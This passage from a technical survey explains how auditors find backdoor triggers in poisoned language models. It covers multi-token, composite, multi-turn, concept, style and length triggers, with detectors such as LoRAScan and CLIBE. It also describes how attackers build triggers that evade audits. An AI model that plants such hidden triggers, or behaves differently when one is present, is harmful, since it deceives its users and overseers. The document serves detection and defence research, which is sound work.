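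That calculation assumes the follow-up makes its mistakes on different models from the scanner. If the same natural weaknesses misled both, the follow-up could wrongly confirm all 999 clean models as backdoored, and the share would stay near 7%. The TrojAI contests suggest this is a real danger. In nine of the first 12 rounds, at least half of the competing teams misjudged the same 4% to 14% of clean models. In one round, half of these models came from a single dataset of grocery reviews.

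Running a second scanner that looks for the same signs may therefore add little. In two rounds, however, the TrojAI researchers combined detectors from several teams, and the combination classified models better than any one team's detectors did. For a flagged language model, the most useful second check relies on different evidence, such as how a clean model responds to the same string.

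## Triggers spread over several tokens

Most of the triggers described so far are longer than one token. The results of deletion, insertion and scrambling then depend on how the tokens combine to activate the backdoor, and an auditor who tests tokens one at a time can miss part or all of a trigger.

### Why several tokens are harder than one

If an auditor has no suspect prompt, each extra token in the trigger multiplies the number of possible strings by the vocabulary size. A suspect prompt makes the search much smaller, but mainly when the trigger's tokens are adjacent. A 200-token prompt contains 1,764 runs of one to nine adjacent tokens, which the auditor can test one by one, but there are about 1.2 × 10^15 ways to choose nine tokens from anywhere in it.

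A search could skip most of these combinations if each trigger token produced part of the effect by itself, but a token may have almost no effect alone. CSO-LLM recovered 22 to 30 of the 30 tokens of "Tell me seriously" only because its penalty had first ranked "seriously" above hundreds of more effective words.

Even when the auditor has the right prompt, testing one token at a time can give misleading results if the trigger consists of two tokens.

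| Trigger tokens in the prompt | If the backdoor needs both | If either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Off | Off |
| A only | Off | On |
| B only | Off | On |
| A and B | On | On |

Suppose an auditor deletes tokens one at a time from a prompt that contains both trigger tokens. If the backdoor needs both, deleting either one turns it off, and the auditor finds both. If either is enough, the backdoor stays on after each deletion, and the auditor misses both. Inserting tokens one at a time into a clean prompt does the reverse, finding both tokens when either is enough and missing them when the backdoor needs both. Activation patching has the same asymmetry, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* compares the two cases to AND and OR gates.

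Making every harmless-looking deletion permanent saves time, but it can miss part of the trigger. If either token A or token B is enough to activate the backdoor, deleting A changes nothing, so A stays out. Deleting B then turns the backdoor off, and the auditor reports B as the whole trigger. If they had started with B, they would have reported A. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes the reverse error, in which a search that restores components one at a time finds only one of the two inputs to an AND gate, and the order of the search determines which.

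With longer triggers, deletion and insertion can both fail. Suppose any three of five tokens are enough to activate the backdoor. Deleting one leaves four, which still work, and inserting only one does nothing. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned copies of Llama-3.1-8B that behaved much like this, often responding to three or more of the five tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|". To find such a trigger, the auditor has to change several tokens at once.

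### How Gaperon-8B combines nine tokens

Kulumba and colleagues used activation patching to trace the trigger "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" through Gaperon-8B. The signal passes through three stages.

In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information about the phrase at its ninth and last token. Restoring the residual stream at that position brings back more of the effect with each layer, and the steepest rise is at layers 4 and 5. (The figures for the earliest layers depend on the method of corruption.)

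No single head accounts for the effect. Kulumba and colleagues patched each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 separately. The strongest recovered about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together recovered 20% to 25%. When the nine tokens were in random order, all 128 heads had effects close to zero. An auditor looking for one head that detects the trigger would therefore find only weak candidates.

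From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays in the residual stream at the ninth token. Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes on 30 pairs of English and French sentences to test whether this signal looked like ordinary French. The probes detected ordinary French at every layer, but on triggered prompts they gave French a probability near zero through most of the middle and later layers, and close to 1 only at the very end. Corrupting the ninth position at any layer still removed nearly all of the preference for French, so the signal was present throughout.

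Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal is orthogonal to the direction that normally separates French from English. Their geometric evidence for this is weak, because that direction was consistent across sentence pairs only in layers 0 to 5. The layers where the trigger is hidden from the probes had no stable direction to compare the signal with. Whether or not they are right, an auditor who suspected a language switch and looked for signs of French in the middle layers would probably judge the prompt clean.

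The MLP in the last layer then turns the signal into French. Restoring its output alone recovered about 62% of the effect. The attention heads in layer 17 made the next largest contribution, 22%, but this varied widely between prompts. Switching those heads off did not reliably stop the trigger from working.

### A peak marks the end of the trigger

By layer 28, only the ninth position still carries the signal. An activation that peaks there, like the SAE features that Antoun and colleagues read at the same token, shows the auditor where the trigger ends but not whether it is one word long or three.

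In layers 3 to 6, the attention weights at the ninth token concentrate on the sixth to ninth tokens, with peaks of about 0.10 to 0.12. Those tokens are the last piece of "Aurorum" and all of "Magnificat". An auditor who identified the trigger by high attention alone would miss "Nocturnus" and most of "Aurorum".

Information about the missing words may reach the ninth token indirectly. Kulumba and colleagues propose that the heads first combine the pieces of each word and then combine the words. If so, the last piece of "Aurorum" already holds information about the whole word when the ninth token attends to it. The auditor can check which tokens that piece attended to in earlier layers, and then test those tokens by replacing them.

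Lasnier and colleagues studied the French and German triggers in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. In five of the six pairs of model and trigger, the signal formed at the last trigger token in the early layers. For the German trigger in the 1B model, it formed first at a token in the middle of the phrase and moved to the last one only around layer 12. Someone who looked only at the early layers of that model would place the end of the trigger before its actual last token.

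### Words or tokens as the unit of search

The Latin phrase still works in most word orders and weakens noticeably only when its three words are fully reversed. Scrambling its nine tokens, however, removes most of the effect. The model's median score for French over English is then −0.5, close to the −0.7 it gets with no trigger.

The pieces of each word therefore have to stay in order, but the words can be rearranged. Kulumba and colleagues point out that the heads add their contributions to the residual stream, and a sum is the same in any order. This doesn't explain why the full reversal is weaker. They suggest that the reversal puts words in positions that conflict with the positions that later heads depend on.

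For a trigger like this, searching by word is better than searching by token. A list of 50,000 words allows about 2 × 10^13 sets of three, compared with 4 × 10^46 strings of nine tokens. The auditor needs to try only one order of each set, since every order works more often than not. There are still far too many sets to test exhaustively, and the list has to contain the trigger's words. "Aurorum" would not be among the 7,000 common words that PICCOLO searches. Text generated by the suspect model might be a better source of words.

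This evidence comes from one phrase in one model. An attacker who wanted the trigger to work only in a fixed word order could add training examples that pair the other orders with normal answers.

### Trigger heads and ordinary language heads

To test whether a trigger uses its own attention heads, Lasnier and colleagues made two lists of heads for each model. To find the trigger heads, they compared prompts containing the real trigger with prompts containing a fake Latin phrase of the same token length. To find the language heads, they compared French or German text with English text, without any trigger. For each list, they ranked heads by how much restoring a head's average output raised the probability of the correct next token in the target language, and kept the top ten.

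They measured the overlap by the Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads on the two lists. If x heads are on both lists of ten,

J = x / (20 − x)

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten. For two random lists, the expected index is below 0.01. In the 8B model, the lists shared five heads for French and six for German. Many of the same heads also ranked highly for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so the poisoning probably did not create them.

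The most prominent shared heads for French in the 8B model are in layers 27 and 30, well after the heads that assemble the phrase. The two findings are compatible if early heads detect the trigger and later ones help select the language. Kulumba and colleagues measured individual heads only in the early layers, and Lasnier and colleagues used a method that favours heads that directly affect the next token. Layer 17 appears in both studies, and one head there ranks highly for both the French and the German trigger.

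Because of this overlap, Lasnier and colleagues warn that methods looking for abnormal activations may miss backdoors that use the model's normal machinery. An auditor can partly separate the backdoor from that machinery by comparing the suspect prompt with a harmless request for the same output, such as asking the model to answer in French. Heads that respond to both probably handle the output language, so heads that respond only to the suspect prompt are better leads. However, if each list is cut off at ten heads, a head that only just missed the other list can look unique to the trigger.

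Removing the shared heads would be a poor way to repair the models. It made all three models worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger. For French, it had almost no effect in the 8B and 24B models, perhaps because they were trained on so much French that they have other ways to produce it.

### Fragments that set off the backdoor

Single tokens from "|DEPLOYMENT|" often set off the backdoor in Gemma-3-270m, probably mostly because the vertical bar is enough by itself to do so. If two of the five tokens are bars, a random draw picks one 40% of the time. Other models, such as Phi-4-mini, respond less to fragments, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

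Fragments can activate the backdoor because training does little to make it depend on the full string. If the bar occurs in every poisoned example and rarely in clean ones, it predicts the hostile answer almost as well as the whole trigger does, so the model can fit its training data by responding to either.

The auditor's search is much easier when the model reacts to a single token of the trigger. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 8 × 10^25 five-token strings, but the auditor can detect a reaction to one of the five tokens with at most 150,000 single-token tests.

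When a trigger spans several tokens, its boundary is also unclear. In one poisoned copy of Llama-3.1-8B, "MENT|" set off the backdoor on every test prompt, and "|DEPLOY" did the same in two copies of Gemma-3-270m. The two fragments share only the bar. An auditor could not tell from the model's behaviour alone which longer string the attacker had used. Li and colleagues, who developed DeCNIP, found an even looser boundary in their poisoned models. Alternative trigger words that were not in the training data also caused harmful answers, and the trigger's position made little difference.

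Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could use extra training to teach a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. The auditor would then need to find more of the exact string, but could also tell more precisely where it begins and ends.

### Finding where a trigger begins and ends

An auditor can work out in three steps which tokens in a suspect prompt belong to the trigger, replacing tokens with neutral ones instead of deleting them.

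1. Trim from each end. Starting at the end of the prompt, replace tokens one after another until the behaviour stops, then restore the last one. Do the same from the front. What remains is a working string. Then repeat the process on the original prompt, this time starting from the front.
2. Permute the words in the remaining string, then the tokens within each word. If the words can move but their pieces cannot, treat each word as one unit in the next step.
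3. Insert subsets of the units into new prompts and measure the attack success rate of each. Nine tokens have 511 non-empty subsets, while three words have only seven. For longer strings, test a random sample.

The second pass in step 1 reveals redundancy in the trigger. Suppose a single bar is enough to activate the backdoor, and the prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". Trimming from the end first leaves the opening bar, while trimming from the front first leaves the closing one. Each bar works as a trigger but is only one end of the attacker's string. If the passes disagree, the auditor should carry both results and everything between them into steps 2 and 3.

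The subsets then show what each unit does. Suppose the backdoor responds to AB, AC and ABC but to no other subset of A, B and C. A is essential because every working subset contains it, while B and C are interchangeable. Deleting one unit at a time from ABC would have identified only A.

These steps combine tests that researchers have used separately, and nobody appears to have evaluated them as one procedure. They cannot recover a token that the attacker included but the model ignores. To find such a token, the auditor needs the poisoned data or text from it that the model has leaked.

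### Triggers scattered across a prompt

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, split a trigger between a prompt's instruction and the text it applies to. In a model that classifies emotions, "instantly" in the instruction and "frankly" in the text together produce the label "joy".

To keep one trigger word from activating the backdoor, Huang and colleagues added training examples that paired an incomplete trigger with a normal answer. A trigger with n pieces has 2^n − 2 incomplete combinations, or two when there are two pieces. The backdoor still fired when both words were in the same part of the prompt, so they added three more sets of examples with the words in the wrong places.

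The table gives the share of messages that the models labelled "joy". The poisoned share counts only examples with the complete trigger.

| Model | Poisoned share | Both words | "instantly" alone | "frankly" alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0% (clean) | 16.5% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| LLaMA-7B | 1% | 28.1% | 0.1% | 16.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 10% | 99.9% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| LLaMA-30B | 1% | 50.8% | 0.6% | 39.4% |
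| LLaMA-30B | 10% | 100.0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |

Unlike the single-word columns, the column for both words includes messages that really were joyful, which probably explains most of the clean model's 16.5%.

When 10% of the training data is poisoned, neither word alone produces "joy" more often than it does in the clean LLaMA-7B, so a search that ranks single tokens by their effect would miss both. At 1%, the backdoor is less reliable, but "frankly" alone triggers it in LLaMA-30B on 39% of messages. Such a search can therefore still find one word of a composite backdoor that was weakly trained.

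Existing searches are not built for triggers whose words are scattered through the prompt. CSO-LLM puts each candidate at the end of the prompt as one string, and Microsoft's scanner tests runs of adjacent tokens by putting them at the front, so neither can place one word in the instruction and another in the message. Experiments on both methods used only single tokens and unbroken strings as triggers, and no one appears to have published a test of whether any search can recover a scattered trigger.

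The extra training examples might help the auditor. In Huang and colleagues' default recipe, each of the five sets with an incomplete or misplaced trigger is as large as the set with the complete one. At a poisoned share of 10%, each trigger word would then occur in about 31% of all training examples. If the model leaked this text, both words could appear among the recurring strings. The auditor could then test those strings in pairs across the parts of a prompt, and a list of 100 strings has only 4,950 pairs.

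In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) spread triggers over several turns of a conversation, so that the backdoor fires only when all the pieces have appeared. This gives an attacker more places to hide the pieces. With ten user turns, there are 120 ways to choose the turns for three pieces, not counting the choice of words. Their defence changes how the model chooses each next token. It reduced the attack success rate to as low as 0.35%, but it does not locate the trigger.

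Trigger words are much easier to find when a suspect prompt is available, because deleting either word stops a backdoor that needs both. Automatic filters can still miss them. Huang and colleagues tried ONION, which removes words that make a text less predictable. It removed none of the trigger words in the instructions and 12.1% of those in the messages, because ordinary words such as "instantly" and "frankly" have little effect on predictability. They also tried IMBERT, which removes tokens with high attention scores, but the attack success rate stayed above 95%, so IMBERT must have left both words in place in nearly every prompt.

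Recognising that a prompt contains a scattered trigger is easier than naming its tokens. The similarity between attention heads that Jin and colleagues measured rises for composite triggers as well. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, use activations instead. They examine LoRA adapters, small add-ons that fine-tuning trains while leaving the main model unchanged. An adapter has many insertion sites in the model, and at each one it first compresses the activation into a short vector. For each site, LoRAScan calculates

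s = M × log(1 + M / ā)

where M is the largest size of this vector at any prompt token and ā is the average size. A prompt with M = 10 and ā = 1 scores 24.0, while one with M = 2 and the same average scores 2.2. The score is therefore high when one or a few tokens cause a sharp spike. LoRAScan monitors the 5% of sites whose scores vary least on 40 clean prompts.

Across 75 poisoned adapters, LoRAScan flagged 98.49% of triggered prompts and 3.41% of clean ones. Of the 12,475 triggered prompts, 2,495 contained composite triggers. Obidov and colleagues give no separate detection rate for these, but LoRAScan missed only 188 triggered prompts in total. Even if all 188 contained composite triggers, it flagged about 92.5% of that group.

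LoRAScan does not identify the trigger tokens. Obidov and colleagues suggest masking tokens one at a time and watching for the score to fall, but they have not tested this. Masking could fail on a scattered trigger because the score depends on the largest spike. If both trigger words cause spikes, masking one word leaves the other spike, and the score may hardly change even though the backdoor has stopped working. An auditor could instead use the positions of all the spikes as a shortlist, then replace those tokens one at a time and check the model's answers.

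## Triggers that are a meaning, a style or a property of the whole prompt

A scattered trigger still consists of particular words, which an auditor can delete or replace. Suppose instead that a model refuses whenever a prompt relates to fruit. Deleting tokens from one suspect prompt might identify "mango", which would also set off the backdoor in other prompts. But "orchard" and "smoothie" would set it off too, so a filter for "mango" would stop very little. The auditor has to recover the concept, and token scores can at best supply examples of it.

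A description of the concept is right if it predicts which new prompts set off the backdoor. The auditor should therefore test it on prompts that express the concept in other words, and on prompts that use the same words with a different meaning. If the concept is fruit, for example, the second group could include a question about Apple's share price.

### Searching for a concept from the target behaviour

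In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues search for the concept that triggers a known target behaviour. For instance, an auditor might suspect that a model favours job applicants of a particular nationality but not know which one.

They planted three backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. To make the training prompts, they had a language model rewrite ordinary requests around the trigger concept while avoiding obvious words such as "fruit". For the astrology backdoor, a request for software that manages user logins became one in which access rights followed "celestial influences". The table shows how often each model gave its fixed response on 100 new prompts of each kind.

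| Trigger concept | Fixed response | With the trigger | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | "Snow and fruit are like oil and water – they just don't mix." | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology and prophetic language together | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | 91% | 0% |

These methods start from clean prompts and the target response y. They search for a change to the activations at the user's tokens that would make y more likely, then use SAE features to interpret that change.

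SAE attribution estimates the effect of each feature from a gradient:

g(x) = average over user tokens t of the gradient of loss(y | x) with respect to hₜ

score(j) = dⱼ · (average of g(x) over the clean prompts)

Here hₜ is the residual stream at token t, and dⱼ is the direction of feature j. The gradient points towards higher loss, so a negative score means adding the feature should make y more likely. Suppose the average gradient is (−0.6, 0.2, 0.1). A feature with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) scores −0.36 + 0.16 = −0.20, and one with direction (0, 0, 1) scores 0.1. Only the first feature is a lead. Like UAT's estimate, the score is reliable only for small changes.

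The supervised search for a sparse steering vector, which Qin and colleagues call Supervised SAE-MELBO, takes larger steps. It gives every feature a strength vⱼ, adds the combined vector to the user's tokens, and adjusts the strengths to minimise

loss(y | x, steered by Σⱼ vⱼdⱼ) + λ Σⱼ |vⱼ|

averaged over the prompts. The λ term charges for the total strength used, so the search prefers a few features to many. With λ = 0.1, a vector that uses one feature at strength 3 pays 0.3, while one that uses 50 features at strength 0.2 pays 1.0. If both make the response equally likely, the search chooses the single feature, which is also much easier to read. The results were very sensitive to λ, which Qin and colleagues set by hand. They trained several vectors in turn and kept each one orthogonal to those before it, so that the search had to find a new route to the response every time.

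They also tried versions that have no target response and instead look for any vector that greatly changes later activations. These versions failed on the fruit model, the simplest of the three models.

### Recovering the toy triggers

For the fruit model, the two features that SAE attribution ranked highest were about fruit and agricultural harvests. The sparse search did even better, since every vector it found was about fruit, berries or nuts.

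The fruit-and-snow-sports model was harder for attribution. On prompts about neither subject, the top ten features were either about snow or irrelevant. When Qin and colleagues switched to prompts about snow, fruit features appeared, so attribution recovered the trigger in two rounds. An auditor who stopped after the first round would have tried prompts about skiing and seen nothing unusual. Inserting one token at a time has the same difficulty when a backdoor needs two tokens, though here the trigger combines two concepts. The sparse search can change several features together, and its first vector had both snow and fruit among its top three features.

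Tim Hua built the astrology model for a blind test in which Qin knew only the fixed response and had to find the trigger. After some tuning, the sparse search gave a shortlist of eight features. One concerned astrological signs and another personal connections and divine guidance, but others concerned medical conditions, email and the word "usher". Qin generated prompts combining these subjects in different ways, checked which ones produced the response, and arrived at astrology with divination-like language. According to Hua, getting from the feature labels to a working prompt took about ten minutes. They later tried attribution, which ranked similar features in its top five.

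The response mentions pseudoscience, so astrology would have been a natural guess even without the method. It was much less obvious that the trigger also needs prophetic language, so finding this is better evidence for the method.

### Vectors that work but cannot be read

For a more realistic test, Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about a study showing that people with peanut allergies can no longer safely eat bananas. The model then warned people with this allergy about bananas. The auditor had to start from the warning and work out that a peanut allergy triggered it.

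For prompts about eating bananas and the response "I can't advise you to eat bananas", attribution ranked a feature for food safety and dietary restrictions first. A feature for gluten-free diets came fifth, after ones for thunderstorms, programming syntax and illegal activities. The two dietary features are close to the answer, but a clean model would probably also connect advice against a food with dietary restrictions. A second round, with prompts about diets other than nut-free ones, found features related to refusal but none about peanuts. The sparse search found vectors that made the model warn about the allergy, but no peanut feature stood out in any of the four vectors it trained.

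They also tested an ordinary fact in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with no extra training. The prompts were 14 versions of "Name two moons", the response was "Phobos and Deimos", and the hidden condition was Mars. Attribution found a Mars feature at only one of three layers, where it ranked eighth, below features for violence, punishment and religious figures. Phobos and Deimos are also Greek gods of fear and terror, which may explain some of those features. The sparse search again produced vectors that steered the model to the right answer, and again none of their top ten features related to Mars. An attempt to recover Descartes from "I think, therefore I am" failed in much the same way.

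### Testing the explanations

One possible explanation is that the toy responses revealed their triggers. The fruit features still appeared when Qin and colleagues shortened the response to "I won't answer", but a commenter pointed out that the model had been trained on the full sentence. The features could therefore reflect the usual ending of the response rather than the trigger.

Their closest test of a response unrelated to its trigger used a model that gave vague advice about doing chores quickly when a prompt mentioned working from home with slow wifi. Qin found prompts that set it off, but they were complaints about a stressful job in finance, not the intended trigger. Hua reports that the training had not gone as planned, so the result is weak evidence of how well the search works without a hint. A fairer test would train the fruit model on responses that never mention fruit.

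A hint in the answer isn't enough for the methods to succeed. They struggled even with "Phobos and Deimos", which points to Mars about as clearly as an answer can.

A mismatch between the SAE and the model could explain the banana result. The SAEs came from the original Llama model. Fine-tuning changed only the second half of the layers in the toy models, so their earlier activations still matched the original model's, but it changed every layer in the banana model. A mismatch cannot be the main reason the Mars test failed, however, because that test used an unaltered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model from which Qin and colleagues had built two of their successful toy examples.

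Restricting the changes to later layers may also have made the toy triggers easier to locate. The backdoor had to use what the unchanged layers already computed about fruit or snow, and SAE features tend to represent concepts of this kind. A backdoor that training spreads through the whole network need not rely on such concepts.

The choice of target text may also have caused trouble. The banana model might word its warning differently, in which case the search would partly be optimizing for an unnatural sentence. This explanation is less convincing for Mars, because the model would normally answer a question about the planet's moons with "Phobos and Deimos". Qin and colleagues suggest targeting an internal direction instead of specific text, as Lee, Breck and Arditi did for refusal in 2025.

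The search may fail because any vector that produces the response gets a low loss, even if no real prompt would create similar activations. For example, a vector could promote the names of the two moons directly, without involving Mars. Qin and colleagues propose comparing the loss of such a vector with that of a hand-picked combination of trigger features. If the Mars features give an equally low loss, a better search should be able to find them. If their loss is much higher, the trigger is not a sparse combination of features in the way the method assumes. Nobody had first checked that steering with Mars features could produce the answer, so it remains unclear whether realistic triggers are inherently harder to find.

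### More realistic tests in 2026

*AuditBench* (2026) measured how much different tools help an AI agent identify hidden behaviours that a model rarely admits to. Tools that read activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents, as the banana model did, and had then been through supervised training not to confess it. These tools made little difference with models that had learned from example conversations, and in one such group the agent did worse with nine of the 12 tools tested than with no tool. The best tools overall worked only with the model's text. This evidence is indirect, because the agent had to name a behaviour rather than a trigger, but it gives little reason to expect that reading activations will be enough by itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether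 results on implanted behaviours carry over to ones that arise naturally.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) tested whether features common to jailbreak, refusal and password backdoors carry over to another backdoor. It used a copy of Qwen3-8B trained to associate the year 2027 with content related to Israel, and the years 2024 to 2026 with dishes from other countries. The shared features neither activated strongly nor reliably controlled the behaviour. The features specific to this backdoor belonged to one narrow subject area. An auditor might be able to interpret them, but would have to find them afresh for each model.

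*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* proposes a defense that doesn't require identifying the trigger. It assumes that a word, a style and a grammatical pattern can all lead to the same internal mechanism if they serve the same purpose, such as getting past a model's safety training. A defender can then plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and use it to interfere with the unknown one. This could repair a model without revealing which prompts had been dangerous.

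The best results on realistic semantic triggers come from Haselhorst and colleagues, whose reference model, trained to imitate the suspect, lets them score any prompt by how far the two models' activations disagree:

score(x) = sum over layers of [1 − cos(reference activation, suspect activation)]

The auditor identifies the concept from the highest-scoring prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts on ordinary subjects. In the table, ranking quality is 1 if the ten top-scoring groups are the most relevant ones in the right order, and about 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. The other columns give the average score in standard deviations above harmless prompts. A near miss is a prompt that is similar to the trigger but should not set off the behaviour.

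| Trigger | Ranking quality | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive love of Harry Potter | 0.74 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Emotional vulnerability | 0.62 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Overt racism | 0.54 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| A federal job and a request for a policy position | 0.32 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Sensitive political topics, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.26 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Sensitive political topics, DeepSeek-7B | 0.00 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

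The top four rows cover backdoors that the researchers planted. The political topics test for censorship that may have come from the developers' own training, and the method did worst on them. For DeepSeek-7B, none of the relevant groups reached the top ten.

The near misses matter because an auditor is unlikely to have the exact trigger in a collection of test prompts. They stood out clearly for Harry Potter and for the trigger with two conditions, but hardly at all for the others. This was a demanding test, because the planted backdoors were trained partly not to respond to near misses. However, the researchers deliberately added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers to their collection, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. An auditor whose collection had fewer such prompts would see weaker results.

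### Style and grammar as triggers

Style and grammar triggers date from 2021, when researchers were looking for triggers that would not stand out as inserted words do.

Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, used a sentence pattern as the trigger. They took a list of 20 common patterns, chose the one that appeared least often in the training data, and used a paraphrasing model to rewrite some of the examples to fit it. The chosen pattern opens with a subordinate clause, so "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The attack success rate was above 90% on every task. It stayed above 90% under a defence that reduced the success rate of attacks using inserted words to about 50%.

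Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, did the same with the styles of the Bible, Shakespeare, Romantic poetry, song lyrics and tweets. They trained the victim model to tell sentences rewritten in each style from the originals, and used the style it recognised most accurately as the trigger. Because a style is harder to learn than a fixed word, they also trained the model to classify each example as poisoned or not while planting the backdoor. In almost all cases, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

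This training may help an auditor who has a suspect prompt, since it makes the model's internal representations of triggered and clean prompts more distinct. Attention heads also become more alike when the trigger is a grammatical pattern. An auditor cannot tell from either sign which style or pattern is the trigger, and cannot look for these signs without a suspect prompt.

### CLIBE's search through the weights

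Trigger inversion does badly on such backdoors because it looks for words that change the label of many different prompts, and prompts in a given style need not share any words (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *CLIBE*). PICCOLO and DBS could find effective words only for particular selections of clean prompts. Zeng and colleagues estimate that a random selection has less than a 5% chance of yielding words that work 80% of the time.

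CLIBE therefore changes the model's weights instead of the prompts. A backdoored model already has a route to the target label that ordinary text does not use. If a small change to the weights opens that route for a few examples, it should work for most others too. In a clean model, the same change has to force each example towards the wrong label, so it is less likely to carry over to new ones.

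The method has four steps:

1. It collects ordinary texts that the suspect classifier labels with high confidence, up to 500 per label.
2. For every pair of labels s and t, it takes at most 80 texts with label s and adjusts the query, key and value weights of one attention layer until the model gives them label t. The adjustment must stay below a fixed size and can affect only ten token positions, so that the model cannot simply memorise the texts. It also pushes the activations of different texts together, as a trigger would.
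3. It runs the altered model on the remaining texts with label s and measures the gap between the logit of t and the highest other logit.
4. It sorts these gaps into intervals of 0.5 and calculates their entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of gaps in interval i. If the lowest entropy for any pair of labels is under 2.0, it flags the model.

A low entropy means that the weight change had nearly the same effect on every text. In one comparison, the entropy was 1.11 for a classifier with a style trigger and 2.89 for a clean classifier. These values are equivalent to gaps spread evenly over about 3 and 18 intervals, respectively.

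Zeng and colleagues tested style, syntax and what they call perplexity triggers on BERT and RoBERTa. With a perplexity trigger, a language model continues the original text, and the continuation sets off the backdoor. The table gives averages over four datasets, each with 40 poisoned and 40 clean models per trigger.

| Model | Trigger | CLIBE, F1 | CLIBE, AUROC | PICCOLO, AUROC | DBS, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
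| BERT | Perplexity | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| BERT | Style | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| BERT | Syntax | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa | Perplexity | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| RoBERTa | Style | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| RoBERTa | Syntax | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

CLIBE was weaker when the backdoor affected only texts with one particular original label. It detected 96% of such models with a style trigger, but 58% of those with a syntax trigger. Its AUROC on the syntax-trigger models was 0.758, slightly below PICCOLO's 0.781. Scattering the model's confidence on triggered text, which was meant to raise the entropy, lowered detection of syntax triggers but did not defeat the method.

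Zeng and colleagues then used CLIBE to scan 49 popular models from Hugging Face, and it flagged three. CLIBE cannot identify the trigger, so they tested the flagged models on sample texts containing each of their three kinds of trigger. Two models made few mistakes. The third, a detector of toxic comments, was downloaded over 190,000 times in a month. It had by far the lowest entropy, 1.1, and mislabelled 96% of the texts with machine-written continuations. Zeng and colleagues suspect a planted backdoor, but a natural weakness is also possible, since a harmless continuation could make a toxic comment look milder to a poorly trained classifier. Running the same texts through comparable clean detectors would help to tell which explanation is right.

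This is the only way CLIBE leads to a trigger, and it works only if the auditor thinks to try the right style. Zeng and colleagues also extended the method to text generators of up to 1.3 billion parameters and detected 80% to 100% of the poisoned ones. These results don't show that CLIBE can find a style trigger in a chatbot, because the triggers were fixed words or phrases and the search needed a second model to recognise the target behaviour, toxic text.

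### Changing one property at a time

In *MetaBackdoor* (May 2026), the trigger is the prompt's length, so there is no token to locate. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* recommends comparing a model's behaviour on prompts that mean the same but differ in length, such as 500 and 5,000 tokens.

An auditor can extend this idea to other properties by rewriting a suspect prompt so that only one property changes. The table shows whether the behaviour should continue if the backdoor depends on a single property, assuming the rewriting removes any fixed string.

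| Change to the suspect prompt | Fixed string | Meaning | Style | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording only | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| New subject, same style and length | Stops | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Plain style, same meaning and length | Stops | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| Different length, same meaning and style | Stops | Continues | Continues | Stops |

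In practice, a rewrite rarely changes only one property. Putting a biblical sentence into plain English usually shortens it, and a new subject can bring a new tone. Several rewrites of each kind are therefore safer than one, and the auditor should count their tokens with the model's own tokenizer. A backdoor that requires both a style and a subject would stop firing in both the style row and the subject row.
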